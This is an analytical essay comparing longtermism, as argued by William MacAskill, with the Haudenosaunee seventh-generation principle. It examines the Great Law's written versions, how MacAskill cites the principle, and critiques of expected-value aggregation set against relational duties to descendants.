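# Longtermism and the Haudenosaunee seventh-generation principle

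## What do longtermism and the seventh-generation principle each say?

Longtermism is the view that people alive today should treat making the long-term future go better as one of their main moral priorities. Philosophers at Oxford, including William MacAskill and Toby Ord, named the view in the late 2010s, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) introduced it to general readers. The seventh-generation principle belongs to the Haudenosaunee, the confederacy of six nations that older English texts call the Iroquois. The Onondaga faithkeeper Oren Lyons states it as a mandate to make every decision with the welfare of the seventh generation to come in mind. MacAskill cites the principle as a sign that concern for future people is common sense, and critics reply that the two views differ in kind. People disagree even about the principle's wording.

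### Longtermism and its arithmetic

MacAskill's case for longtermism has three steps: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and people alive now can make their lives go better. To support the first, he imagines dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail, where the shards would cut a child just as badly in a hundred years as next week. The second rests on humanity being young compared with the lifespan of a typical mammal species. Most of the factual argument is about the third, because it requires that some actions today, such as preventing a war that could end civilisation, have effects that do not fade over the centuries.

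The conclusion makes the long-term future a key priority, but not necessarily the only one. Strong longtermism goes further, holding that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions made today. Its defenders have developed several technical versions of this claim.

Longtermists usually compare actions by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a town council can pay for either a clinic that will certainly save ten lives this year or a sea wall that has a 1 in 100 chance of saving two thousand people from a flood a century from now. The wall's expected value is 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 20 lives, and the clinic's is 10. On expected value alone, the council should build the wall, even though it will probably save nobody.

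That calculation depends on two assumptions, which a critic can attack separately. The first is aggregation, adding up benefits and harms to different people so that enough small or improbable gains can outweigh a large loss. Here, two thousand people's slim chances outweigh ten certain deaths. The second is temporal neutrality, the claim that a benefit or harm counts the same whenever it occurs. If the council discounted future lives by 3 per cent a year, as economists often do with future money, the wall would be worth about one life instead of twenty, and the clinic would be clearly better.

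The sum also leaves out who the people are. A councillor whose mother needs the clinic has a reason to prefer it that isn't included in the sum. Philosophers call it partiality when someone gives extra moral weight to people with whom they have a special relationship, such as family or fellow citizens. A relational obligation is a duty that arises from a particular relationship, for example to ancestors, descendants or land. The Haudenosaunee sources contain many such duties.

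### The Great Law and its written versions

The Haudenosaunee nations are the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga, Seneca and, since the early eighteenth century, the Tuscarora. Their Great Law of Peace, also called the Gayanashagowa, is an oral constitution. Tradition credits it to a prophet known as the Peacemaker, or Deganawida, who united five warring nations with the help of Hiawatha. Arthur Parker's *The Constitution of the Five Nations* (1916) reports that certain chiefs took on the task of learning the law, and that belts and strings of wampum (shell beads) helped them recall each provision. Many of those belts were lost or destroyed, and in 1898 the Six Nations in New York entrusted the rest to the state's university.

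Historians disagree about when the Haudenosaunee League was founded. Western historians have mostly favoured the middle of the sixteenth century, after first contact with Europeans, or 1451, the year of a solar eclipse that they connect with the tradition. In *A Sign in the Sky*, Barbara Mann and Fields (1997) argue for 31 August 1142. Supporters of the sixteenth-century date cite the defensive palisades built around Iroquois towns in about 1550 as a sign of the warfare that the League ended. Mann and Fields answer that people had also built palisades from about 800 to 1300, and that those built around 1550 were defences against Europeans. They also cite the Keepers, the recognised oral historians, whose dates range from about 1000 BCE to 1390 CE. That range gives little support to a specific day, but all the dates fall before contact with Europeans. Even a secure date for the League's founding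 would not establish when any particular sentence of its law originated.

According to Mann and Fields, the Keepers made no deliberate effort to write the law down until the late nineteenth century, when they feared that it would die with them. Seth Newhouse, a Mohawk, produced one version in 1885 and reworked it later. The chiefs of the Six Nations council in Ontario compiled another in 1900, and Chief John Arthur Gibson recited the law in 1899 and 1912. Parker, the archaeologist of the New York State Museum, based the 1916 book on two manuscripts, Newhouse's and the chiefs', that came to light at the Six Nations reserve in Ontario in 1910. Albert Cusick, a New York Onondaga-Tuscarora and an authority on the law, spent more than a month correcting Newhouse's English. Parker thought the result about as accurate as a free translation could be, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on single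 words.

Outsiders usually quote Parker's edition, but its standing among the Haudenosaunee is mixed. *Meddling with the Great Law was and still is standard practice*, an article in the newspaper Two Row Times, reports that three chiefs certified Newhouse's draft in 1897 as a true embodiment of the constitution's principles. Mann and Fields regard the unpublished 1885 manuscript as more complete than the one Parker printed. A review in Reading Religion of a recent study of the law credits Gibson with the most complete version. The historian Rick Hill stated in an affidavit for a land-claim case that the Newhouse version is rejected, but *The Great Law story of condolence as told by Seth Newhouse*, an editorial in Two Row Times, strongly disputes this. The editorial puts the number of versions in circulation at around 24.

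### Law 28

The passage most relevant to future people comes from Newhouse's manuscript, and Parker printed it as law 28. It describes part of the ceremony for installing a chief, whom Parker calls a "lord." The candidate brings four short strings of shells, tied together at one end, as his pledge to live by the constitution and exercise justice. The council's speaker holds them up, presents the new chief to the other side of the council fire, and sends the strings across. The other side accepts them, crowns him with deer's antlers, the emblem of his title, and tells him what the office demands.

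Most of the speech is about the chief's temperament. His skin must be "seven spans" thick, meaning proof against anger, offensive actions and criticism. (A span is the width of a spread hand, so seven spans are about five feet.) He must be patient, and firm but tender. In council he must forget self-interest, and he must not ignore the warnings of his "nephews and nieces" when they chide him for an error. The Two Row Times editorial explains that Newhouse used family words for political roles. The chiefs are brothers, the warriors are nephews and the women are nieces, so the speakers are telling the chief to accept correction from the people.

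The duty to future generations comes at the end. The chief must seek the good of all the people and keep in mind "not only the present but also the coming generations", including those whose faces are still beneath the ground, "the unborn of the future Nation".

These words make care for the unborn a condition of holding office. They give no number of generations, and no rule for cases where the living and the unborn want different things. The unborn here are also members of a particular people. Other articles in Parker support this reading. One has the five nations bound together like arrows so that they may legislate for future generations, and another vests the land in the clans among the nations "and their posterity" as a birthright. The Haudenosaunee Confederacy's *Confederacy Structure* describes the appointment of a chief today as a sacred duty to secure the future of clan members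 for generations to come. The nation was not limited to people related by blood, since the law offered shelter to any outsider willing to obey it (and provided for war on nations that refused it three times), but a chief's duty was to the nation's own members, born and unborn.

### Where the seventh generation comes from

Most people know the principle from a different sentence: "In every deliberation we must consider the impact on the seventh generation." Smithsonian Magazine's *On Climate Change* prints it as a statement of the Great Law, but the sentence does not appear in the written transcriptions. In law 28, the number seven describes the thickness of the chief's skin, and the clause about coming generations a few lines later gives no number.

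The usual printed source for the idea is a short essay by Lyons, *An Iroquois Perspective* (1980), in a volume on American Indians and the environment. Lyons is faithkeeper of the Turtle Clan of the Onondaga Nation, responsible for maintaining its customs and history. He describes attention to the seventh generation as "one of the first mandates given us as chiefs", and asks those in charge, "Where are you taking them? What will they have?" He is writing about the duties of an office he holds, and does not claim to be quoting a text.

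In *Seventh Generation Sustainability*, an essay for the US National Association of Scholars, Peter Wood suspects that the seventh-generation principle is "a modern myth disguising itself as ancient Native American lore". Wood searched a published text of the Great Law for the familiar sentence and found nothing like it. He traced one popular version to the president of Seventh Generation, a household goods company named after the supposed quotation. Wood suggests that someone may have misremembered the seven spans or made the rule up. He also finds it implausible that a council could foresee the effects of its decisions 150 years on, and thinks the advice is too vague to help anyone decide whether to build up the economy or leave resources in the ground.

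Wood is right about the wording, and people should stop printing the sentence as the text of the Great Law. Wood's larger charge is weaker. Wood raises it as a set of open questions and admits to having had no library at hand. The company cannot be the origin, because it opened in 1988, eight years after Lyons's essay. Wood does not mention that essay and refers to Lyons only as one of the contemporary Native Americans willing to go along with the myth, which assumes the conclusion. Lyons's recollection is evidence of what the oral law contains, because his office is to keep that law, but it does not prove how old the principle is.

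The transcriptions omit parts of the tradition, so the absence of a seventh generation from them proves little. Parker reports, for example, that Newhouse cut every reference to the Long House, the confederacy's image of itself, because older chiefs associated it with a later religious movement. Mann and Fields argue more generally, in their dispute over dates, that the Keepers are "competent witnesses in their own behalf". *Kayanerenkó:wa* (2018) is a study of the Great Law by Kayanesenh Paul Williams, a lawyer who has spent decades as counsel for Indigenous nations. Its part on the constitution includes a section called "Considering the Coming Seven Generations". Another section covers the procedure for amending the law, which the Haudenosaunee call adding to the rafters and which means the law can contain a rule that its founders never stated.

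Haudenosaunee speakers usually claim more than that. In his 2004 lecture *The Ice is Melting*, Lyons traces the instruction to the Peacemaker, who he says told the leaders a thousand years ago not to think of themselves, their families or their own generation. PBS's *Seven Generations* includes a nearly identical statement from Lyons. Both are good evidence of what Haudenosaunee leaders now teach, but not of what anyone taught before 1980. PBS also gives the instructions that the Seneca chief Ely Parker received in 1851, but the wording is almost exactly that of law 28 as printed in 1916. The passage stops before the coming generations, and its only mention of seven is again the thickness of the skin.

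The principle's duty to the unborn is better documented than its number seven. The duty appears in both the earliest full transcriptions and present teaching, often in the same image. Lyons (1992), whose address to the United Nations opened its year of Indigenous peoples, spoke of future generations looking up from beneath the ground, and the Seneca faithkeeper G. Peter Jemison told PBS much the same. Rick Hill, a Tuscarora, described to PBS a community that reaches from the first people on the earth to those not yet born, with the living "in the middle" to bridge the gap. He rejects Newhouse's version, but evidently not the duty. How old the number seven is remains unsettled, and anyone who cites it as a thousand-year-old rule is relying on oral testimony.

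### Counting to seven

The speakers also differ over which generations count and what is owed to them. The 1980 essay judges a decision by its effect on one distant generation. In the PBS statement, Lyons speaks of "the seven generations coming", which includes all the generations in between, and says the purpose is to let them enjoy what people have today. The Onondaga clan mother Audrey Shenandoah, whose words appear in *We are responsible for seven generations*, says that leaders must not make decisions that bring pain or suffering seven generations on, and that individuals have the same mandate. A duty to avoid harm is less demanding than a duty to benefit, and it is easier to fulfil when the future is hard to predict.

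Lyons said in the 2004 lecture that the Onondaga council tries to look seven generations ahead, but that the view is "pretty murky" and keeps getting worse. He explained that a generation for the Haudenosaunee is a lifetime of eighty years, which puts the seventh about 560 years away, further than most of his readers assume. At the more usual twenty-five years per generation, it would be 175 years away.

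Another reading, common in popular retellings, puts the living person in the centre and counts three generations back and three forward. If a generation is twenty-five years, this covers the seventty-five years before one's birth and the seventy-five after one's death. On this reading, the duty to future generations stops at great-grandchildren, and there is also a debt to great-grandparents. Hill's picture of the living as a bridge roughly fits this count, but Lyons and Shenandoah both count all seven generations forward.

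## How do MacAskill and other longtermists use the principle?

MacAskill cites the principle in a single paragraph of the first chapter of *What We Owe the Future*, late in a section on why future people count. It follows the broken bottle example and everyday ones such as building museums to last and taking care with radioactive waste. He writes that concern for future generations is common sense "across diverse intellectual traditions". His example is the Great Law of Peace, under which the confederacy's lords are to "have always in view not only the present but also the coming generations". He adds that Lyons expresses this as a seventh-generation principle, and quotes two sentences from him.

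### What the citation supports

MacAskill uses this evidence to support only the first of the three premises in his case for longtermism, that future people count. A few paragraphs later, he explains that he is not claiming that present and future people deserve equal weight, only that future people "matter significantly". His argument from numbers starts in the next section, where he estimates that eighty trillion people are still to come if humanity lasts about a million years at its present population. That argument does not draw on the Haudenosaunee. MacAskill does not call them longtermists or say that their ethic is equivalent to his, and readers who take the passage to show that the two are "compatible" are going beyond what he says.

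The example works well for this limited purpose. People who require a chief to keep the unborn in mind clearly think that the unborn count. But it is weak evidence of agreement across "diverse" traditions, because the paragraph covers only one. The nearest thing to a second is a proverb, quoted just before, about old men planting trees whose shade they will never enjoy. Its origin is unknown, according to What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, though some people call it ancient Greek or Chinese.

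MacAskill's quotation from the Great Law stops just before the words that identify the coming generations as "the unborn of the future Nation". Without those words, the sentence could refer to anyone who will ever live, as his argument requires, rather than only to the future members of one people. The missing words were available to him, since the bibliography of *What We Owe The Future* lists an online copy of Parker's English text as his source.

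He trims Lyons's words in a similar way. His notes cite page 173 of the 1980 essay for both parts of the quotation, so he has not joined statements from different occasions. But the first ellipsis removes Lyons's remark that looking ahead is one of the first mandates given to chiefs. Without that remark, a duty of chiefs reads more like a general moral outlook, although an attentive reader can still tell from MacAskill's mention of "Lords" whom the law addresses.

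He does avoid the most common mistake about the principle, since he takes the number seven from Lyons and not from the Great Law.

### Kin or Atlanteans

MacAskill next asks how much future people count, and gives two reasons for favouring people alive now. The first is partiality. Our special relationships with family, friends and fellow citizens are often stronger with people in the present. The second is reciprocity. We have a reason to repay the teachers, shopkeepers, engineers and taxpayers who have benefited us, but future people have not benefited us.

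MacAskill accepts both reasons but thinks his conclusion still holds. He writes that "the future is like Atlantis" and imagines that we discover a vast civilisation there, at the bottom of the sea. The waste we dump poisons its citizens, and they recycle our sunken ships for scrap metal. He argues that we should give serious thought to how we affect the Atlanteans, even though we have no special relationship with them and no benefits to repay.

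MacAskill presents the Haudenosaunee as people with a general concern for the future before he discusses relationships. Two paragraphs later, he brings in relationships only as a reason to favour the present, whereas in law 28 they are a reason to care about the future. The unborn belong to the nation, so they are fellow citizens, and MacAskill thinks we may give extra weight to fellow citizens. A chief can therefore care about these descendants out of partiality, but the Atlantis analogy treats them as strangers.

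MacAskill could answer that the analogy only sets a minimum. If even strangers have a claim on us, then descendants who are also kin have at least as strong a claim, and his argument doesn't rule out a stronger one. That is logically sound, but he gives extra weight to special relationships only when discussing people in the present, so a reader could easily conclude that we have no such relationships with future people.

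The two views can also lead to different decisions. Suppose a nation must bury toxic waste either under its own valley or on an empty coast that another people will settle in two hundred years. The waste would harm the same number of people in either place. If future people are like Atlanteans, the two groups have equal claims. Someone who sees the valley's future inhabitants as kin has an extra reason to spare them, and will need some other principle to protect the settlers on the coast.

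The analogy also fails because the Atlanteans exist whatever we do, whereas people alive now affect who is born in two hundred years and what land, laws and language they inherit.

MacAskill also uses other images for the future. A reviewer in The Philosopher points out that MacAskill opens the book by asking readers to imagine living every human life in turn, which presents the debt to the future as an obligation to oneself. Early in the first chapter, he also says that we can act as trustees for future generations. A trustee looks after something on behalf of particular people, which is close to a chief's duty under the Great Law, but MacAskill does not connect the two.

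MacAskill comes closest to a relational obligation in a note to his remarks on reciprocity. He writes that we may not benefit from what future people do, but we benefit enormously from what past people did. They bred the plants whose fruit we eat, built up medical knowledge and fought for the reforms that shaped our legal systems. He suggests that this may give us a reason to "pay it forward". If so, reciprocity does not simply favour the present, and the main text is misleading on this point. MacAskill is still not describing a debt of kinship, because he means benefactors of humanity in general, not the ancestors of a particular people. Toby Ord puts much more emphasis on the idea of paying it forward.

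### The principle as a forerunner

Other longtermists make the bolder claim that the Iroquois developed and taught the principle before the colonisation of North America, and that modern thinkers "reinvented" similar concepts. One introduction for newcomers says this when it asks why, if so much of longtermism is obvious, people are only now noticing it. Its examples of reinvention are *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit, and *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), by the journalist Jonathan Schell.

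The evidence does not justify such confidence in the date, because only oral testimony places the number seven before colonisation. The word "reinvented" is even harder to defend. MacAskill can call a concern common sense if many people share it in some rough form, but reinventing an idea means arriving at much the same one. Parfit asked how to compare outcomes in which different people, and different numbers of people, would exist, and Schell wrote about nuclear war and human extinction, whereas Law 28 is about whom a chief should keep in mind.

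The same writers report that people in the past almost never thought it was up to them whether humanity's future went well. This seems to conflict with the example of a council that considers how its decisions will affect the seventh generation. The two are compatible only if the council was concerned with a nation's welfare, not humanity's survival, which makes "reinvented" seem even less apt.

A story MacAskill told before the book came out is also hard to reconcile with the citation. In *What we owe the future*, a lecture for the psychologist Steven Pinker's class at Harvard early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he used the philosopher Peter Singer's image of an expanding moral circle. He suggested that in the hunter-gatherer era the circle was perhaps confined to oneself, one's family and one's community. Nation-states and "big gods" religions widened it to a whole nation, ethnic group or faith.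 In the last couple of centuries people began to include everyone in the world, and the "final stage" is to include all generations.

In this story, concern for the unborn comes after concern for all living foreigners. The Great Law does not follow that order, since it gives chiefs a duty to unborn members of the nation but no comparable duty to living people outside it. MacAskill could reply that the final stage is concern for everyone who will ever live, and that a chief's concern for one nation's descendants belongs to a middle stage, but then the Haudenosaunee are not an example of the concern he wants readers to adopt.

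It would be better to drop the idea of a single sequence, because how many living people someone cares about and how far ahead they look are separate questions, and a society can do well on one and badly on the other. MacAskill was cautious about the first stage, though, and it does not describe the Haudenosaunee, who farmed and lived in towns. In the book's first chapter he makes only the milder claim that longtermism extends the ideals of movements such as those for civil rights and women's suffrage.

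### If the concern is old, what is new?

Longtermism grew up within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of using time and money that do the most good. A critic from inside that movement has pointed out that citing the Haudenosaunee creates a dilemma. The older the concern for the future is, the better it supports MacAskill's claim about common sense, but the less there is for longtermists to have discovered. Longtermists coined the term "longtermism" in 2017 and presented the view as an important new idea that should redirect philanthropy. Yet MacAskill cites both the Haudenosaunee and the Long Now Foundation, a Californian non-profit that has since 1996 encouraged people to think ten thousand years ahead.

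As a practical test, the critic also asks longtermists to name a promising action that people could take soon, that longtermists were the first to propose, and that would not be worth taking anyway for the sake of people alive today. The critic has found none that meets all four conditions.

Longtermists usually reply that although concern for future generations is old, geologists and cosmologists only recently worked out how long the future could be. People also began to acquire the means to end that future only with the invention of nuclear weapons.

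Even on Lyons's long count, seven generations come to about 560 years. MacAskill's estimate of eighty trillion people over a million years averages 80 million births a year, or about 45 billion people in 560 years. Someone who cared about everyone on earth for the next seven generations would therefore be considering about one in 1,800 of the people in his estimate.

MacAskill also argues that people alive now have unusual influence. The world economy once took many centuries to double, and its most recent doubling took nineteen years. He calculates that growth of even 2 per cent a year cannot continue for another ten thousand years, because every atom within reach would have to produce far more than the whole world economy does today. He concludes that we live in a brief period of rapid change, in which a small effort could affect the state civilisation eventually settles into.

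This is a good answer to the complaint that longtermism is an old idea with a new name. However, the Haudenosaunee example doesn't support the parts of longtermism that are new. A reader can find the principle appealing without agreeing that eighty trillion possible people should dominate today's decisions, or that anyone can predictably help them.

The reply also fails the practical test. MacAskill calls decarbonisation a "proof of concept" for longtermism, but he also says its health benefits alone would justify it, since air pollution from fossil fuels kills about 3.6 million people a year. A better defence is that longtermism can change how much a cause deserves without adding any new causes. Someone who already wants to prevent human extinction for the sake of people alive today might spend far more on preventing it after counting later generations.

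### The charge of borrowing

Another objection is that longtermists borrow from the Haudenosaunee without engaging with them. The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte makes a similar criticism in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), though of writers on climate change, not longtermists. Whyte argues that some "allies", outsiders who want to support Indigenous peoples, portray them as survivors of an earlier epoch whose wisdom could save everyone else. Whyte objects that this places Indigenous peoples in a period of history they did not choose, ignores what colonialism has already done to them, and treats them as resources for the advancement of humanity.

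The introduction for newcomers is open to some of this criticism. It places the principle in the time before colonisation and then moves on to modern authors, as if the Haudenosaunee had stopped teaching it. But Lyons published his essay before either of the books that supposedly reinvented the idea.

MacAskill does better, because he quotes Lyons as a contemporary and does not present himself as anyone's rescuer. Still, he shows little curiosity about the confederacy. The notes to What We Owe The Future include a paragraph on whether Shakespeare addressed his sonnets to a young man, but they only cite sources for the Great Law and Lyons, and do not mention the competing versions of the law.

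Later in the chapter, MacAskill writes that in 1700 "no one lived in a democracy". He explains in a note that he excludes societies without full statehood, even if their people deliberated together and limited their leaders' power. Lyons describes the confederacy's government as a democracy based on the will and rights of the people. MacAskill's definition may be defensible, but he never mentions that it might exclude the confederacy, whose constitution he has just quoted.

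MacAskill also leaves the Haudenosaunee League out of the chapter's list of people who set out to influence the distant future and succeeded, which includes Horace, Thucydides and the founders of the United States, whose constitution has lasted almost 250 years. The League would have been a good example for his third premise, that people today can improve the lives of future people. It is older than the US constitution on any of the dates historians propose, its law takes account of people not yet born, and its chiefs still take office.

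MacAskill mentions the tradition in one paragraph, as an example of a widely shared concern, so he does not need to give a full account of it. He names his sources, and their full texts support his modest point. Haudenosaunee speakers have also offered the principle to outsiders. Lyons recalls that a leader asked him in 1992 to explain "the exact words of that seventh generation", and that he did. In *Looking Toward the Seventh Generation*, a lecture at the University of Arizona, Lyons (2008) presented Indigenous values as a source of instruction for people in general.

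Lyons might not welcome every use of the principle. In an interview with the journalist Tim Knauss, he complained that companies' annual reports never include the cost of the natural resources the companies use. Knauss then remarked that more and more businesses were talking about seventh-generation philosophy.

Critics of longtermism also borrow from the Haudenosaunee. In *Seventh Generation vs. (sigh) ‘Longtermism’* (Resilience, 2023), Christopher MacDonald, a translator in South Wales, contrasts the kinship in seventh-generation thinking with longtermist arithmetic. The piece is much less well sourced than MacAskill's paragraph. MacDonald relies on what "is said" about Haudenosaunee councils and invents a conversation in which people of the seventh generation share MacDonald's low opinion of longtermists.

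No Haudenosaunee writer appears to have published a response to MacAskill, so it is not known whether Lyons or other keepers of the Great Law would object to how he uses the principle.

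## Is adding up expected lives different in kind from obligation to descendants?

Critics who think the two differ in kind give three reasons. First, longtermists ground the duty to future people in welfare, while the Haudenosaunee speakers ground it in a relationship. Second, longtermists judge an action by its consequences, which all come after it, while several Indigenous philosophers think duties to the future include repairing past wrongs. Third, longtermists add up lives. No critic has worked out the whole argument, and some of its best material comes from writers who never mention longtermism.

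### Welfare or kinship

Two essays from March 2023 make the comparison directly. For MacDonald, in Resilience, the seventh generation are "future kin" who share a connection to the same land and its spirits, and people considered them more to keep the bonds of kinship alive than to produce sustainable outcomes. The journalist Richard Fisher draws a gentler contrast in *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it* (2023), an essay for Vox. Fisher sets the principle beside Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, and contrasts both with a "god-like" view that adds up well-being across time. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of longtermist work, helped pay for the book behind the essay, so Fisher is not a hostile critic. Fisher also calls longtermism a modern variant of the older duty to posterity, which suggests a difference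 of degree.

Neither essay explains how a relationship with people who do not exist yet could create a duty. Māori philosophy offers one detailed answer. Watene's *Indigenous Philosophy and Intergenerational Justice* describes whakapapa, or genealogical connection, as a system of relationships that goes back to the origins of the universe and "as far forward as can be imagined". The word literally means placing in layers. A person's relatives include animals, plants, land and waterways as well as people, and the Māori way of asking who someone is can translate as "who are your waters?"

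The Māori are a Polynesian people of Aotearoa New Zealand whose language, concepts and law are distinct from those of the Haudenosaunee. Watene's chapter discusses neither the Haudenosaunee nor longtermism, so it is not evidence of what the Great Law means, and the contrast with MacAskill is an inference from the chapter.

The contrast is still real. Suppose a city could drain its river and supply everyone with the same amount of clean water from a desalination plant. If nobody's welfare suffers, now or later, someone who counts only human welfare has no objection. On Watene's account, the people of the city have lost a relative and failed in a responsibility towards it. New Zealand's Te Urewera Act of 2014 reflects this way of thinking. It gives a forest legal rights in order to strengthen the forest's connection with the Tūhoe people.

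Watene also disagrees, in effect, with MacAskill's remark that future people do nothing for us. Only our descendants can bring about the world we hope for but will not see, and only they can decide how to remember us, so in that respect we are the powerless ones. This is a weaker form of reciprocity than paying a shopkeeper, because nothing our descendants do will reach us, but many people care whether their work outlives them.

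A good longtermist reply is to ask about everyone outside the relationship. In Fisher's essay, the researcher Cecil Abungu recounts that young Meru men in Kenya used to raid a neighbouring community's cattle every year, but left some behind so that the next generation could raid too and win the same status. This duty to descendants harmed the neighbours. Anyone who counted welfare impartially would have considered the neighbours' children as well.

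Kinship need not stop at one's own descendants, however. *Time as Kinship* (Whyte 2021) defines it as a bond of mutual caretaking and guardianship, which can hold between a mentor and a student or between whole societies. Whyte is Potawatomi, one of the Anishinaabe peoples of the Great Lakes, and so writes from a third tradition. Such bonds need trust, consent and reciprocity, and the unborn can't consent. In the earlier essay on science fiction, Whyte suggests an imagined dialogue instead, in which people ask what their ancestors and descendants (the Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both) would make of the present.

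That dialogue gets harder the further in the future the descendants are. A council can make a fair guess at what its great-grandchildren would want done about a river, but it can hardly guess what people would want in 900,000 years. Kinship of Whyte's kind seems to extend more easily to other living peoples than to people in the very distant future, which is nearly the opposite of how longtermists extend concern.

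### Debts to the past

Whyte's main subject is time. People who tell time in identical units, such as years, experience climate change as a ticking clock. Whyte compares this to speed chess, where a player who is short of time makes familiar moves without questioning them. People can also tell time by the state of their relationships, which Whyte calls kinship time. They ask how much trust there is, how it broke down and what would restore it.

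The example is Mareña Renovables, a wind farm in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. Its backers meant it to be the largest in Latin America and to avoid 879,000 tons of greenhouse gas emissions. Some of the region's Indigenous people resisted it because they feared for their land, faced threats when they raised concerns and were not properly consulted. The people of the region did not object to wind power as such. The project ended in 2018, largely because its developers had disregarded Indigenous rights, including the right to consent. Whyte concludes that responsible relationships have to come first, and that cutting carbon now and thinking about consent later repeats the behaviour that caused the problem.

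In the Grist interview *To solve the climate crisis we must first repair our relationships*, Whyte dates the start of the climate crisis to several hundred years ago, because the industries driving it took root in the Americas on land taken from Native people. Whyte is arguing about climate policy and does not mention longtermism in the essay or the interview, but the argument extends easily to anyone who thinks humanity is in unusual danger and must act fast.

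An action's expected value depends only on its possible consequences and their probabilities, not on what happened beforehand. Suppose a government took a valley from a nation a century ago, and can now afford either to return it or to build a hospital elsewhere that would do slightly more good. On expected value, it should build the hospital, because the theft matters only so far as it affects someone's welfare from now on. On a relational view, the government owes the valley to that nation, and helping other people doesn't fulfill that obligation.

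In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) makes a related argument, though without discussing the seventh-generation principle. Crary argues that longtermists judge welfare from an abstract "point of view of the universe", a phrase from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. This lets them compare people anywhere and at any time, but they can't recognise injustices that depend on a particular history and on the absence of reparations. Some effective altruists answer that nothing stops them from studying social movements or using historical evidence. Crary thinks this reply fails because the method itself hides what they would need to see.

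Crary is right that repair cannot count as something owed in a pure calculation, but people who calculate can still understand the wrong. A person can know exactly how a government stole a valley and still ask what good returning it would do. Crary also says outright that the argument does not distinguish weak longtermism from strong. This weakens it somewhat, because someone who holds that the long-term future is one key priority among several can also hold that governments owe repair for the wrongs they committed.

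MacAskill does recommend looking to the past, but for a different purpose. As Kent and Lazarus note in *What We Owe the Past* (2024), he ends his book with an image from Aymara, a language of the Andes, in which the past lies in front of us and the future behind. He concludes that we should plan as if walking backwards into unknown terrain. Watene starts from a nearly identical Pacific saying and also takes it to mean that we can see the past better than the future. She adds that people who face their ancestors are accountable to them, have to face one another over the injustices they have inherited, and must remake the world with and for those who come next.

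Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, argues that longtermists inflate the future until the past hardly matters as a basis for action. Like Kent and Lazarus, Kessler draws on the German critic Walter Benjamin rather than Indigenous thought, so the complaint does not depend on any one tradition.

Longtermists can reply that repair often serves the future too. The wind farm avoided none of the 879,000 tons of emissions it was expected to prevent, and developers who had considered the effects of losing people's trust would have consulted them properly. This reply is fair, but it supports repair only when repair benefits the future.

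They can also point out that physical processes set some deadlines. Whyte told Grist that kinship cannot be established quickly and may take years. Greenhouse gases keep accumulating in the meantime. Whyte says kinship time is "no less adamant" about limiting climate change, but does not say what to do if rebuilding trust takes too long for that. The case for repairing relationships first is strongest where a project needs people's land or consent. It is much weaker as a rule for every danger, since a government shouldn't have to settle every historical claim before deflecting an asteroid.

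### Sixteen billion expected lives

The disagreement over aggregation is the sharpest of the three, as MacAskill's illustration shows. He imagines 80 trillion people living over a million years, or about 8 billion a century. At that rate, seven generations of 25 years each, or 175 years, would include 14 billion people, which is 0.0175 per cent of the total.

Suppose a policy cuts the risk of human extinction by 0.02 percentage points, say from 1 per cent to 0.98 per cent. On the simplest model, extinction would happen soon and prevent all eighty trillion lives, so the cut is worth 0.0002 × 80 trillion = 16 billion expected lives. This is more than the number of people who will live in the next seven generations, even though the policy has a 99.98 per cent chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. With Lyons's longer, eighty-year generations, the seven would include about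 45 billion people, and the cut would have to be 0.056 percentage points to match them, but the method would be the same.

This crude model assumes that humanity will last the full million years if it survives this one danger. If there were also a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction in every later century, humanity could expect to last about a thousand centuries, and the same cut would be worth 1.6 billion lives instead of 16 billion. The model also counts a life that never begins as a loss, which many philosophers dispute, and it assumes that somebody can measure a change of 0.02 percentage points. Other longtermists use far larger populations. Kessler quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

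Suppose a council has enough money for only one of two things. It can secure the land and water of a community in which 5,000 children are born each generation, or 35,000 people over seven generations. Or it can pay for research that cuts extinction risk by 0.02 percentage points. A council that adds up expected lives would compare 16 billion from the research with at most 35,000 from securing the land and water, and the second figure assumes that all 35,000 people would otherwise die. By that reasoning, it should fund the research even if the cut in risk were only one in two billion.

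A council that took its duty to be relational would probably secure the water, because it owes the water to these people and cannot meet that duty by helping others. Partiality towards its own community would not be enough to explain this choice. Suppose a second council cares about nobody outside the community, and adds up all of the community's descendants over the million years. At 5,000 a generation for 40,000 generations, there would be 200 million of them. A cut of 0.02 percentage points is then worth 40,000 of the community's own expected lives, which is still more than 35,000, so this second council would give up the water for the sake of its own descendants.

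So favouring one's kin is not enough to block the longtermist conclusion. The council also has to refuse to trade what it owes to one generation for a small chance of many later ones. Most parents would likewise refuse to leave a child without water to slightly improve the odds that the family line lasts a million years. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, makes the related argument that we have reason to care less about the far future because equal concern would make our own lives less authentic and less meaningful.

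Refusing to add up lives at all would be a mistake, though. A council that can dig a well in only one of two villages with equal claims will usually choose the larger one, and law 28 requires a chief to seek the good of all the people. Of the eight billion people alive today, 0.02 per cent is 1.6 million, so anyone who thinks that numbers matter even a little has a strong reason to fund the research for the sake of the living alone.

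A defender of relational duties can accept this and still deny that a large enough sum cancels a duty. But the defender then has to say when expected lives should take priority over the duty, and none of the critics does. If the research would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, for example, a council that chose the water would be risking the lives of the people it meant to protect.

### Seven generations or all of them

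Near the end of MacDonald's essay, an imaginary longtermist complains that seven is "an artificially low number" and says one should start with the 1,000th generation, or the 100,000th. MacDonald is joking, but many people do think the two views differ mainly in how far into the future they extend.

MacDonald's reason for stopping at seven is that it marks the limit of physical contact. Someone in the middle could hold a great-great-grandparent's hand as a child and a great-great-grandchild's hand in old age. But those hands would span nine generations, since seven runs only from great-grandparent to great-grandchild. Contact also cannot explain the limit for Lyons or Shenandoah, who count all seven generations forward.

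A more serious problem with a contrast based on the horizon alone is that the mandate, like whakapapa, has no cut-off if every generation inherits it. Today's council considers the seventh generation, the next generation's council considers the eighth, and so on for as long as there are councils.

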